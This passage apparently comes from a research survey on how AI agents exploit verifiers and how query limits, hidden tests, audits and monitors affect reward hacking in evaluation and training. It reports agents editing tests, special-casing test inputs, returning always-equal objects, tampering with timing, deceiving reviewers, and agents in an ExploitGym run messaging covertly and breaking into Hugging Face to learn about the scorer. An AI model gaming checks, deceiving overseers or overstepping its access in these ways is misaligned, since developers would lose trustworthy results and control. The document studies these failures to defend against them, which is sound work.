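Hiding a verifier's tests or labels doesn't hide its results. The leaderboards in earlier sections kept the correct labels secret but returned scores, while SpecBench withholds both its second set of tests and their results.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

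Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. They started from two established benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short, self-contained programming puzzles) and SWE-bench (real bugs in large software projects), and used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong answer, such as 3 where the specification implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the wrong test appears alongside the correct one, so the same call has to return both 2 and 3. They instructed agents to prioritize the specification and not to change the tests, so an agent that follows these instructions scores zero.

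By default, agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Agents cheated in four ways: editing the tests, writing code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer, writing code that counted its calls and changed its answer on the second, and returning an object that compares equal to anything. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

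When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary SWE-bench problems. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on the ordinary problems. Read-only access worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing the tests. It did nothing to stop agents from writing special cases for the tests or using an object that compares equal to everything.

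Hiding the tests is unusually effective on these tasks because passing a one-off test requires a particular wrong answer, which the agent can't know without seeing the test. An agent that failed to cheat may have been just as willing to. Many accepted errors come from something the tests leave out, like the SpecBench databases whose parts worked separately but not together, and an agent can make such errors without seeing any tests. The near-zero rate is therefore strong evidence about hacks that depend on the content of the tests, but weak evidence about other hacks.

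The benchmark also measures the effect of the verifier's answers. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench problems from 80% to 83% and cheating on conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. Few real tasks have contradictory tests. If 5% did, the extra feedback would add about 29 honest solutions and two or three cheats per 1,000 tasks. However, the agents could read the tests in both conditions, so feedback might matter more to agents that can't.

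Letting agents report a flawed task made a much larger difference. Zhong and colleagues told agents to submit a set phrase if they found an error in the task, and doing so ended the run immediately. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with a fairly small loss in performance on ordinary problems. Cheating by Claude Opus 4.1 fell much less. Stricter instructions also cut GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%, with every test still accessible.

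These models are all from 2025, so the percentages are out of date. On tasks from the same benchmark, Vaid's GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated 7% of the time when working alone, and Claude Opus 5.5 agents never did. The ranking of open, read-only and hidden tests should stay accurate for longer, because it depends on what a model has to do to cheat, not on how often it tries.

### A scoring function in plain view

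On RE-Bench, o3 hacked in about 30% of runs, compared with 0.7% on HCAST, which is the 43-fold gap mentioned earlier. The model could read the whole scoring function only on RE-Bench, and METR suggests that seeing it may also have prompted the model to consider hacking.

Some of the hacks would have been hard to write without seeing the scorer. When o3 was asked for a fast program to run on a graphics chip, it wrote code that searched the running scorer for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. The code also switched off a step the scorer needed to measure the running time, so the program appeared to finish almost instantly.

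But METR also looked for hacks differently on the two sets, which already differ in difficulty and software. On RE-Bench, staff inspected suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found hacks. HCAST scores can't exceed 1, so METR used another model to flag suspicious runs there. They warn that they may have missed some, and a less thorough search on HCAST would inflate the ratio. These differences probably don't explain all of the 43-fold gap, but nobody can tell from this comparison how much of it comes from the visible code.

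### What an agent can guess

Hiding the verifier's code doesn't help much if the task description reveals how the verifier works. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 command-line tasks from five agent benchmarks. They gave three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) the task description and told them to look for shortcuts, but withheld the verifier's code. The models hacked 323 of the tasks, or 16%.

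That count may be low. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, report the same total of 3,632 successful hacks, but across 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, the number of hackable tasks went from 13 to 47 out of 89. The two papers probably differ in how they treat tasks that appear in more than one benchmark.

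Most of the exploits in the published examples can be found by asking how someone would test the request. One task requires a virtual display on which a certain command lists three screen resolutions. An agent replaced the command with a script that prints those three resolutions. Another task requires a program that diagnoses failing disks, and an agent wrote one that ignores the diagnostic data and relies on file names such as "healthy_ssd". A third agent had to add a setting to a configuration file. It added the setting as a comment, which has no effect, but the verifier searched for the text and found it.

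The agents were told to cheat, so 16% and 22% are the shares of tasks that these models could hack, not the shares they would hack in ordinary use. Both figures are also lower bounds on the share of tasks that can be hacked, since a better model or more attempts could find hacks that these three models missed.

Some hacks are much harder to guess. KernelBench asks for fast programs for graphics chips and scores them by dividing a reference program's running time by the submission's. An agent can therefore improve its score by slowing the reference down. One agent that had read the scoring code found the reference program in memory and made it do pointless calculations before each timed run, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Agents with access to the scoring code used this hack twice on that task, while agents without access never used it in 49 attempts. As with the 1,000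 clean tries in an earlier section, zero in 49 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, so a few hundred attempts without the code could well turn up the same hack.

### Attack rates with and without the code

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale. They told three models to hack 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with three attempts per task, and either hid the verifier's code or let the model read it. They repeated this for three versions of each verifier, including the original, which shares a workspace with the agent, and a separated version, which runs in its own sandbox and receives only a specified list of output files.

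The hardened version is the separated version after up to 15 rounds of repair. In each round, a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, looks for a hack with access to the verifier's code, and a second agent patches whatever it finds. The patch is kept only if known honest solutions still pass and a fresh agent can still solve the task.

| Model | Version of the verifier | Attempts that hacked it, code hidden | Attempts that hacked it, code shown | Honest attempts that passed |
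|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | 43.5% | 82.4% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Separated | 19.9% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hardened | 7.8% | 49.3% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Separated | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Hardened | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 23.2% | 83.3% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Separated | 19.9% | 78.4% | 81.4% |
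| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hardened | 8.2% | 40.2% | 79.1% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always hacked the original verifier when it could see the code. Hiding the code reduced its success rate to 70%, hardening the verifier but leaving the code visible reduced it to 63%, and doing both reduced it to 12%. This is probably because hardening removes most of the hacks an agent could guess, and many of the remaining hacks depend on details of the code. Honest agents lost almost nothing in either case, since they never had the code.

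The benefit of hiding the verifier depends on the tasks. On KernelBench, separating the verifier was enough to cut the success rate to about 3% or less for attackers without its code, while attackers with the code still succeeded in 74% to 97% of attempts. On SETA, a large collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, attackers without the code still hacked the hardened verifiers in 20% to 35% of attempts.

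Hiding the verifier's code also becomes less useful when other people publish the hacks. Given a list of publicly documented exploits, Claude Opus 5 hacked the original Terminal Bench verifiers in 95% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 88%, about as often as when they could read the code. Gemini 3.1 Pro got no benefit from the list. After separation, the listed exploits mostly stopped working, and attackers who followed the list did worse than attackers without it.

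These experiments also show roughly how much a cap on attempts would help when the verifier is already hidden. Against the hardened verifiers with hidden code, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 12.1% of attempts. With three attempts per task, it hacked 17.6% of tasks at least once, compared with the 32% expected if all tasks were equally easy to hack, because it repeatedly hacked the same weak tasks. A cap of one attempt would have protected only about a third of the tasks it hacked.

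The people testing a verifier should still have full access to it. When Zeng, Zhong and colleagues hid the verifier's code from the weaker model that searches for hacks during hardening, the repaired verifiers were easier to hack, even for attackers who also couldn't see the code. Claude Opus 5 hacked them in 25.8% of attempts.

### Hiding the test items but returning scores

In Anthropic's April 2026 study, agents sent predictions to a remote scorer, and one of them recovered test labels from changes in the score. An August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), made that much harder. In it, Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions. A separate evaluator ran each model on three to five benchmarks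 and returned the scores, and the agents never saw a test item. They couldn't recover labels as the April agent did, because an agent can't change the model's answer to a single item without knowing what the item is.

The secrecy was only partial, because the agents knew the names of the public benchmarks they were working on and could search the web. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 therefore read each method's code before it ran and rejected any method that used benchmark data. For each of the ten kinds of behavior, Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark that the agents' instructions never mentioned. In all ten cases, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on this secret benchmark, so at least part of the improvement was real.

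After the runs, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4%. In ten of them, the agent wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Neither approach produced a method that reached the top three. The most common cheat, in 26 transcripts, was to run the same method again and hope for a luckier score. One agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". This was the only cheat that succeeded, lifting one already effective method into the top three. It needs no knowledge of the test items, so hiding them can't prevent it. Averaging several runs of each method before ranking them would reduce it.

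The study doesn't show that hiding the items caused the low rate, because Chen and colleagues introduced the hidden items together with the code reviewer, the isolated data and several other safeguards, and they did not run a version with the items visible. They tested removing the shared forum, the literature review and internet access one at a time, but not the safeguards. The agents also ran on a newer model than those in April and had a different job.

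The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

### Agents that went looking for the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a particular software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, and about 700 later carried out the attack on Hugging Face mentioned in the first section.

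Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had written. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that within hours the agents had worked out how to compute the flags and could have submitted them for full marks. But the agents had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended flaw, though OpenAI's version had no such check.

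The agents held back a cheat that would have worked and spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. They tried to swap the target program for an easier one and to fake entries in their own transcripts. They also wanted to know how the scorer worked, and some hoped to find records of earlier runs on Hugging Face that would show them.

An agent normally can't learn anything from its final submission, because its run ends there. Agents in the group got around this by leaving scripts that would message the others when the scorer opened the flag file. This could ruin the sender's own score and only helped agents still working. OpenAI had in effect allowed each agent one verifier query with no answer, and the agents began to get answers by sharing the results.

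Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. Of these, 97 showed an interest in learning about the scorer or getting access to it, and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions for about 30%. An AI model classified the motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its classifications in detail. They also found the two motives hard to tell apart, because a record of an earlier run might contain both a solution and clues about the scoring. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives a simpler account, in which the agents were trying to find the answers online.

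### Can secrecy make things worse?

If the investigators are right about the motive, hiding how a verifier works can give agents a reason to break into other systems to find out. The July incident is the best evidence for this worry, but the agents had other reasons to misbehave.

The secret scorer might have caused no trouble if the tasks had been solvable, but many were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898, or 22%, that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents could also run for days, and agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. The main model involved had received training that emphasized persistence and working with other agents.

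Training had also rewarded tricks like this model's before. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a software library that the developer had hidden. It could send inputs to the library and check whether its own outputs matched. Rather than rely on these queries, the agent found a way to write files where the library was stored, used this to get at the original, and copied it. The training process rewarded the copy.

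Telling the agents how they were scored might not have been better in July. If OpenAI had told them that it checked only the flag, many would probably have submitted the flags they had computed. That would have ruined the test results but done far less harm than an attack on another company. Announcing and carrying out a real check of the transcripts might have discouraged this simple form of cheating, but agents with impossible tasks might still have looked for a way past the check.

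Hiding a verifier's existence has a related weakness, because a capable agent may suspect that it is being checked whether or not it is. The ExploitGym agents believed there was a transcript reader, which OpenAI never set up. In some of METR's 2025 tests, o3 wrote code to read an answer key that wasn't there. An agent that expects hidden information may look for it even if the developer has never mentioned any.

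Other measures may reduce the temptation to cheat without revealing the tests. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments after the incident, agents on ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. Letting agents report that a task is impossible, as *ImpossibleBench* does, might also have helped. Wijk and colleagues found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human to what the others were doing, but none did, and some thought they had nobody to tell.

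The evidence lacks an experiment that varies only the secrecy of the scorer. Such an experiment would give two groups of agents the same mix of possible and impossible tasks and the same budgets, describe the scorer fully to only one group, and count how many agents in each group tried to get at the scorer. Neither investigation of the July incident reports such a comparison, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine how training had shaped the agents' behavior.

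## What can be limited during training?

A model makes far more verifier queries in training than an agent makes on any one task. A run of 1,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 16 attempts at each prompt, makes about two million verifier queries. If one attempt in a million contains a particular hack, the run will produce that hack about twice on average and has an 87% chance of producing it at least once. Training then reinforces the hack, so it can become more common at later steps and persist after training ends.

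Most of the experiments below use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a training algorithm in which the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt and the verifier scores each one. A response's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

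Training reinforces a passing response most strongly when few others in its group pass. If eight responses in a group of 16 pass, each of the eight has an advantage of about 1, but if only one passes, its advantage is 3.75, according to a formula in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). On a task that the model can't solve, that one response may well be a hack.

Hiding the score from the model makes no difference during training, because the training algorithm uses the score to update the model's parameters even if it never appears in the model's context. Developers can limit feedback only by cutting steps, prompts or attempts, which also reduces honest learning. To keep the chance of ever producing a one-in-a-million hack below 10%, the run above would have to end after 51 steps.

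Some models also learn the hack before reinforcement learning begins. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which researchers first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained a hack. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

### Random errors mostly slow training down

A developer could leave the number of queries alone and make the verdicts less reliable. Let *a* be the false-positive rate, the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong response, and *b* the false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a correct one. A correct response then earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − *b*, and a wrong one with probability *a*. If the true verdict is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and the errors depend on nothing else, then

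expected reward = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × true verdict.

Subtracting the group's average removes the constant *a*. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, the average gradient (the change training makes to the parameters) is 70% as large as with a perfect verifier and points in the same direction. Gupta and Joshi note that this is exact only if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing adds another factor.

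Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show in a simplified model of GRPO that the sign of 1 − *a* − *b* determines whether training improves the model. If it is positive, training eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier, but takes longer. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, the model gets steadily worse. In their experiments on Python problems, training also switched from improving the model to worsening it at zero. False positives reduced accuracy more than false negatives did. With 1 − *a* − *b* = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors.

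The pattern of the errors matters too. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on short Python problems and flipped all the verdicts in some groups of responses. Flipping a whole group reverses its advantages, so with 30% of groups flipped, the average training signal is 40% of its normal strength. The final score fell by only about two percentage points. Flipping the verdicts on 10% of individual responses did more harm, probably because one false pass among 15 failures gets a very large advantage. The experiments were small, so although the measured loss with 20% of groups flipped was under one point, the true loss could be almost three.

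Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised one Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model may have seen the test before, since it could reconstruct more than half of the problems from their first 60%. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen models, so the field may be overestimating how much noise training can tolerate. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of questions.

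Random errors in the verifier's verdicts are no better a defense against reward hacking during training than when an agent is working on a task. Flipping some verdicts lowers the expected reward of accepted hacks and correct solutions by the same amount, so the model learns both more slowly.

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using 128,000 verdicts per run. They started with a perfect verifier and added one kind of error at a time. Random errors mostly delayed learning. But when the verifier accepted any response that contained a certain word, the models learned to use the word.

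When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of reasoning that was mostly correct. Soon nearly every response passed, so all the advantages were close to zero and accuracy stopped improving. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python code, made up the output, and lost the ability to do the arithmetic.

The table compares these results with those for random errors. The first row averages two late checkpoints, while the other Python rows use the best checkpoint.

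| Task | Verifier's errors | Score | Score without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Flips all verdicts in 30% of groups | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| Python | Flips the verdicts on 10% of responses | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| Python | Whatever errors a 30-billion-parameter AI judge makes | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| Python | Whatever errors a 4-billion-parameter AI judge makes | 70.4% | 90.0% |
| Math | Flips all verdicts on 40% of questions | 72.0% | 75.9% |
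| Arithmetic | Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 85.6% |
| Arithmetic | Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 85.6% |

A verifier's error rate before training poorly predicts how good the trained model will be. In another test, Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept answers close to the right one. When it accepted only near misses that were too high, or only those that were too low, it made fewer errors at first than when it accepted both, but the trained model was worse. This was probably because the model learned to err in the accepted direction.

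Two better predictors of the outcome were how common the rewarded behavior was at the start and whether it tended to come with correct answers. Uncommon phrases that came with wrong answers became rarer during training, even though the verifier always accepted them. This is mildly reassuring about one-in-a-million hacks, but it is weak evidence because the phrases in this test appeared in 5–15% of responses at the start.

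Real test suites can also be less dangerous than these artificial triggers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models on ordinary tests that accept some wrong programs. The share of reward going to wrongly accepted programs did not grow, and held-out performance barely fell, even though close to half of that reward went to programs with real bugs. This may be because each test suite misses something different, so no single habit gets past all of them.

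A model learns to exploit a flaw more easily when every task shares it. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why a security policy allows or blocks a request. A good explanation cites the few features that decided the outcome, and the researchers could compute its true quality exactly. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so citing nearly every feature always worked, and the model learned to do this. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with an exact verifier raised true quality to 0.871 on average.

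Random errors were nearly as harmful in that experiment. When the verifier had a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features, true quality ended at 0.678. Errors at that rate affect about 80% of explanations, which is much more noise than flipping 15% of verdicts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software, hacking did less than half as much damage, and they could not find out why.

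### When hacks take over

Moya and colleagues work out when hacks gain ground on correct solutions. Divide the model's outputs into correct solutions, hacks and rejected outputs. For each kind, let *s* be the change in the model's parameters that raises the log-probability of that kind fastest. As before, *q* is the share of accepted outputs that are hacks. With a fixed verifier that accepts every correct solution, *q* grows exactly when

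(*s*_hack − *s*_correct) · (*s*_correct − *s*_rejected) + *q* × |*s*_hack − *s*_correct|² > 0.

The dot stands for a product that is positive when two changes point in broadly the same direction. The first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is therefore positive if learning to prefer correct outputs over rejected ones also teaches the model to prefer hacks over correct outputs. Suppose correct programs usually print their results in the format the tests expect, and hacks always do. Learning the format would then help hacks more than correct programs.

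The second term, the hack bias, is never negative. It grows with *q* because hacks supply more of the reward signal as they become more common, so hacking can reinforce itself. But leakage can be negative, and if it is strongly negative, the share of hacks shrinks.

In the simplest case, the model has one correct solution and one hack, with separately adjustable probabilities. Training then raises the hack's probability relative to the solution's whenever the hack is already more likely. Training would favor the real solution on a task that the model solves on 20% of attempts and hacks on 0.1%, but it would favor the hack on a task that the model almost never solves. Neural networks are more complicated because learning one task changes the model's behavior on others. Still, the simple case agrees with the earlier result that independent tries are most dangerous on tasks the agent can't solve.

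The share of hacks can grow without immediately making the model worse. While acceptance is rising quickly, correct solutions and hacks can both become more common. As acceptance approaches 100%, any further growth in hacks must replace correct solutions. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, correctness kept improving when hacks began as 10% of accepted outputs. It rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell from the start when they began as 50%.

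### Why the verdicts can't separate hacks from solutions

Moya and colleagues have shown that a monitor can't determine from the training record alone whether hacks exist. They extend this result to identifying which outputs are hacks when hacks are known to exist. Two worlds can differ only in which accepted outputs are correct and which are hacks. The verifier accepts the same outputs in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. If an output is correct in one world and a hack in the other, a monitor that labels it correctly in one will mislabel it in the other.

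The same argument applies to any attempt to correct the training. An adjustment that suppresses hacks in the first world suppresses correct solutions in the second. No method that relies only on the verifier's answers can guarantee fewer hacks without risking the loss of correct solutions, even with more queries to the same verifier. A cap on training steps has the same limitation, because it prevents the model from learning hacks only by halting all learning.

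An audit distinguishes correct solutions from hacks among the outputs the verifier accepts. Moya and colleagues use audits to compute a correction that makes known hacks less likely, but before applying it they remove any part that would change the overall acceptance rate. Under their assumptions, any probability the correction takes from hacks then goes to correct solutions.

One experiment tested auditing on a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a wrong answer that ended in the right two. After ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of the model's outputs passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted output raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The task is a toy, and the model had learned the hack beforehand,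 but the experiment shows that a small number of true answers can greatly improve correctness.

### Which outputs to audit

Li and colleagues studied how to use a limited number of audits in two more realistic settings, each with a weak verifier that takes few resources to run and a strong, reliable one. In the first, Qwen3-4B solved programming problems from LeetCode and could cheat by supplying its own test function. In the second, Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-3B had to combine given numbers to reach a target and could cheat by changing the target. The models already hacked on about a quarter of attempts before training continued for 40 steps, with 256 responses per step.

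In each step, the method audits whole groups, starting with those in which the weak verifier accepted the fewest responses, until it has checked a set fraction of all accepted responses. A hack in a group with few accepted responses usually has a large advantage, so catching it prevents a large update in the wrong direction.

The penalty for a caught hack is just as important. On LeetCode, an accepted response earns 3.5 points and an ordinary failure earns 0.5. If all the accepted responses in a group are hacks and the auditor lowers their rewards to 0.5, every response has the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues instead lower them to −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it, so the group's advantages are reversed. In one comparison with eight groups audited per step, hacks made up 46% of responses in the last ten steps when caught hacks received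 0.5, and 0.04% when they received −2.5.

The next table shows the LeetCode results with the strong penalty. Ranges and pairs of figures come from repeated runs.

| Accepted responses audited | Order | Responses that were hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% |
| 33% | Single responses at random | 46–56% |
| 33% | Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| 10% | Groups with the fewest passes first | 40%, 45% |
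| 20% | Groups with the fewest passes first | 0.1%, 0.3% |
| 33% | Groups with the fewest passes first | Near zero |
| 100% | | None |

The threshold for the audit budget is somewhere between 10% and 20%. Below it, audits catch too few hacks to outweigh the reward for the ones they miss. Multiplying the correction by about three made a 10% budget work in one run. With a much harsher fixed penalty at the same budget, hacking fell to 2%, but it climbed to 10% by the end of the run and to 45% when training continued.

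Suppressing hacks did not always improve correctness. On new LeetCode problems, models trained with random group audits hacked about half the time and models trained with the better order almost never did, but both solved about the same number of problems. Presumably, the hacks were mostly on problems the models would otherwise have failed. On Countdown-Code, models trained with 28% of accepted responses audited in the better order solved 5.3 percentage points more of the new problems than models trained with random group audits, and came within about two points of models trained with everything audited.

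Two other methods chose audits at random and scaled up the corrections to match a full audit on average. They also reduced hacking on Countdown-Code, but their solve rates on the new problems were 6 to 12 points lower. Full audits didn't cause this drop, so Li and colleagues attribute it to the randomness of the corrections and the choice of responses to audit.

These are good results for so few checks, but the models were small, the runs were short, and hacking had already started. Nobody knows whether it would return in a longer run. The strong verifier was also reliable and practical to run on every response. If it missed certain kinds of errors, training would push the model toward them. The method adds queries to a better verifier while the weak one still judges every response, so it does the opposite of limiting queries.

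### Stopping early

Ending a run early is the most direct way to limit queries in training. It would clearly have helped in the simulation where correctness rose and then fell, much as quality did in best-of-N with a flawed reward model. It would not have helped in the simulation where correctness kept rising. In the simulation where correctness fell from the start, not training at all would have been best.

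No fixed number of steps is safe. In the arithmetic experiments, a verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by step 50. Gupta and Joshi report a model that was hacking an AI judge by about step 170, a logic verifier whose scores diverged from true quality around step 250, and another AI judge that was not hacked until about step 450. These runs used different models and tasks, so even a developer experienced with one task could easily misjudge how soon hacking will start on the next.

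A developer therefore has to find the peak with an independent test of correctness. Running the test every 100 steps in a 1,000-step run would produce only ten scores. By the standards of earlier sections, that is too few to overfit a large test, and the training algorithm never uses the scores.

### Staying close to the starting model

Many training runs subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the model's KL divergence from its starting point. For a single prompt, if the model could produce any probability distribution over outputs, the best balance between reward and penalty would be to make each output's probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β).

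If a hack starts with a one-in-a-million probability and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty uses the hack 2.2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05. The penalty can strongly suppress a rare hack, but a developer who sets β slightly too low may get almost no protection. The penalty suppresses an equally rare correct solution just as much.

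When correct solutions and hacks both earn 1, the penalty keeps their ratio the same as in the starting model. This is better than letting hacks take over, but it can't reduce their share, just as a cap on independent tries can't. In a real network, learning one task also changes behavior on others, so the ratio may shift. Moya and colleagues prove that penalties of this kind can't guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct solutions, because they rely only on the model and the verifier. Rad and colleagues find that a KL penalty makes training more stable but can't make up for a bad verifier.

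The penalty also has a drawback when the verifier makes random errors. Gupta and Joshi explain that the model then settles at a lower accuracy, which depends on the error rate, and that training for longer may not close the gap.

### Replacing the verifier as the model improves

A developer who can't afford a better verifier for the whole run might use it for part of the run. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed verifiers with a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier at every tenth step got past most of the stalls in accuracy, but preventing the "python" collapse required it at every second step. In most cases the models still kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct answers.

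In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes a verifier that changes during training. Alongside the usual tests, a monitor reads the full log of a coding agent's actions and penalizes known shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix on GitHub. After each stretch of training, a second AI reviews recent logs for new shortcuts and adds them to the monitor's list.

Such shortcuts spread because training rewards whatever passes more often. In the logs, agents retrieved a published solution in only 4% of attempts, but those attempts passed 72% of the time, against 60% overall. Without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training while the rate of passes without a known shortcut fell sharply.

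With the monitor, passes that used a known shortcut fell from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%, averaged over three benchmarks. Passes with no known shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. A rise this large is decent evidence that the agents learned to do more of the work themselves. But the same monitor classified the passes, so any pass that used a shortcut missing from its list would count as having none.

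Fixing a verifier during training can also lead to a cycle of new exploits and further fixes. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, rewarded a medical question-answering model when GPT-4o-mini found its claims supported by evidence. The model first learned to give very short answers, which contain few claims to check. When the researchers blocked that, it stopped searching for evidence, and later it switched to languages other than English, which the checker could not handle. With all the fixes in place, its answers were about as good as those of a model trained with a small medical classifier. That classifier found far fewer claims supported and never led to such a cycle.

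## What does a limit cost honest work, and how should it be set?

How much a query limit costs honest agents depends on how soon extra feedback stops being useful, and this varies a lot between tasks.

### How long feedback keeps helping

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, gave 18 language models up to six attempts at each HumanEval problem, with feedback after each failure. The value of attempt *t* roughly followed

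E(*t*) = E₀ × e^(−λ*t*),

where E₀ is the share of problems solved on the first attempt and λ sets how quickly later attempts lose value. Most models lost 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts.

This decline is probably partly a selection effect, because the problems left after two attempts are the hard ones. But models also got stuck on their own failed approaches. Clearing the conversation and starting again, within the same six attempts, raised Llama-3.1-8B's final score from 72.6% to 82.3%. The problems were short and most of the models are old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved all the problems in about two attempts, so we can learn little from this test about current agents.

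Results vary more on harder tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let six models submit up to 999 answers per task. The models learned whether each answer was correct in half of the runs and received only an acknowledgement in the other half. The table shows gains over the first submission in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gain with verdicts | Gain without verdicts | Submissions for 90% of the gain, with verdicts | Same, without verdicts |
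|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.2 | 9.3 | 13 | 12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16.0 | 12.7 | 3 | 4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 15.7 | 12.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Terminal Bench (command-line tasks) | 12.4 | 8.4 | 5 | 14 |
| FrontierMath (advanced math) | 7.5 | 5.3 | 3 | 3 |

A cap of three submissions would have kept about 90% of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro but lost much of it on Humanity's Last Exam. Some of the exam's gain from further submissions probably comes from guessing, since each "incorrect" verdict rules out an answer. The gains without verdicts overstate the benefit to a user, because a run counted as a success if any submission was correct, and a user wouldn't know which one to keep. All the figures also count any answer that passes the benchmark's grader as a success, so hacks would count as gains.

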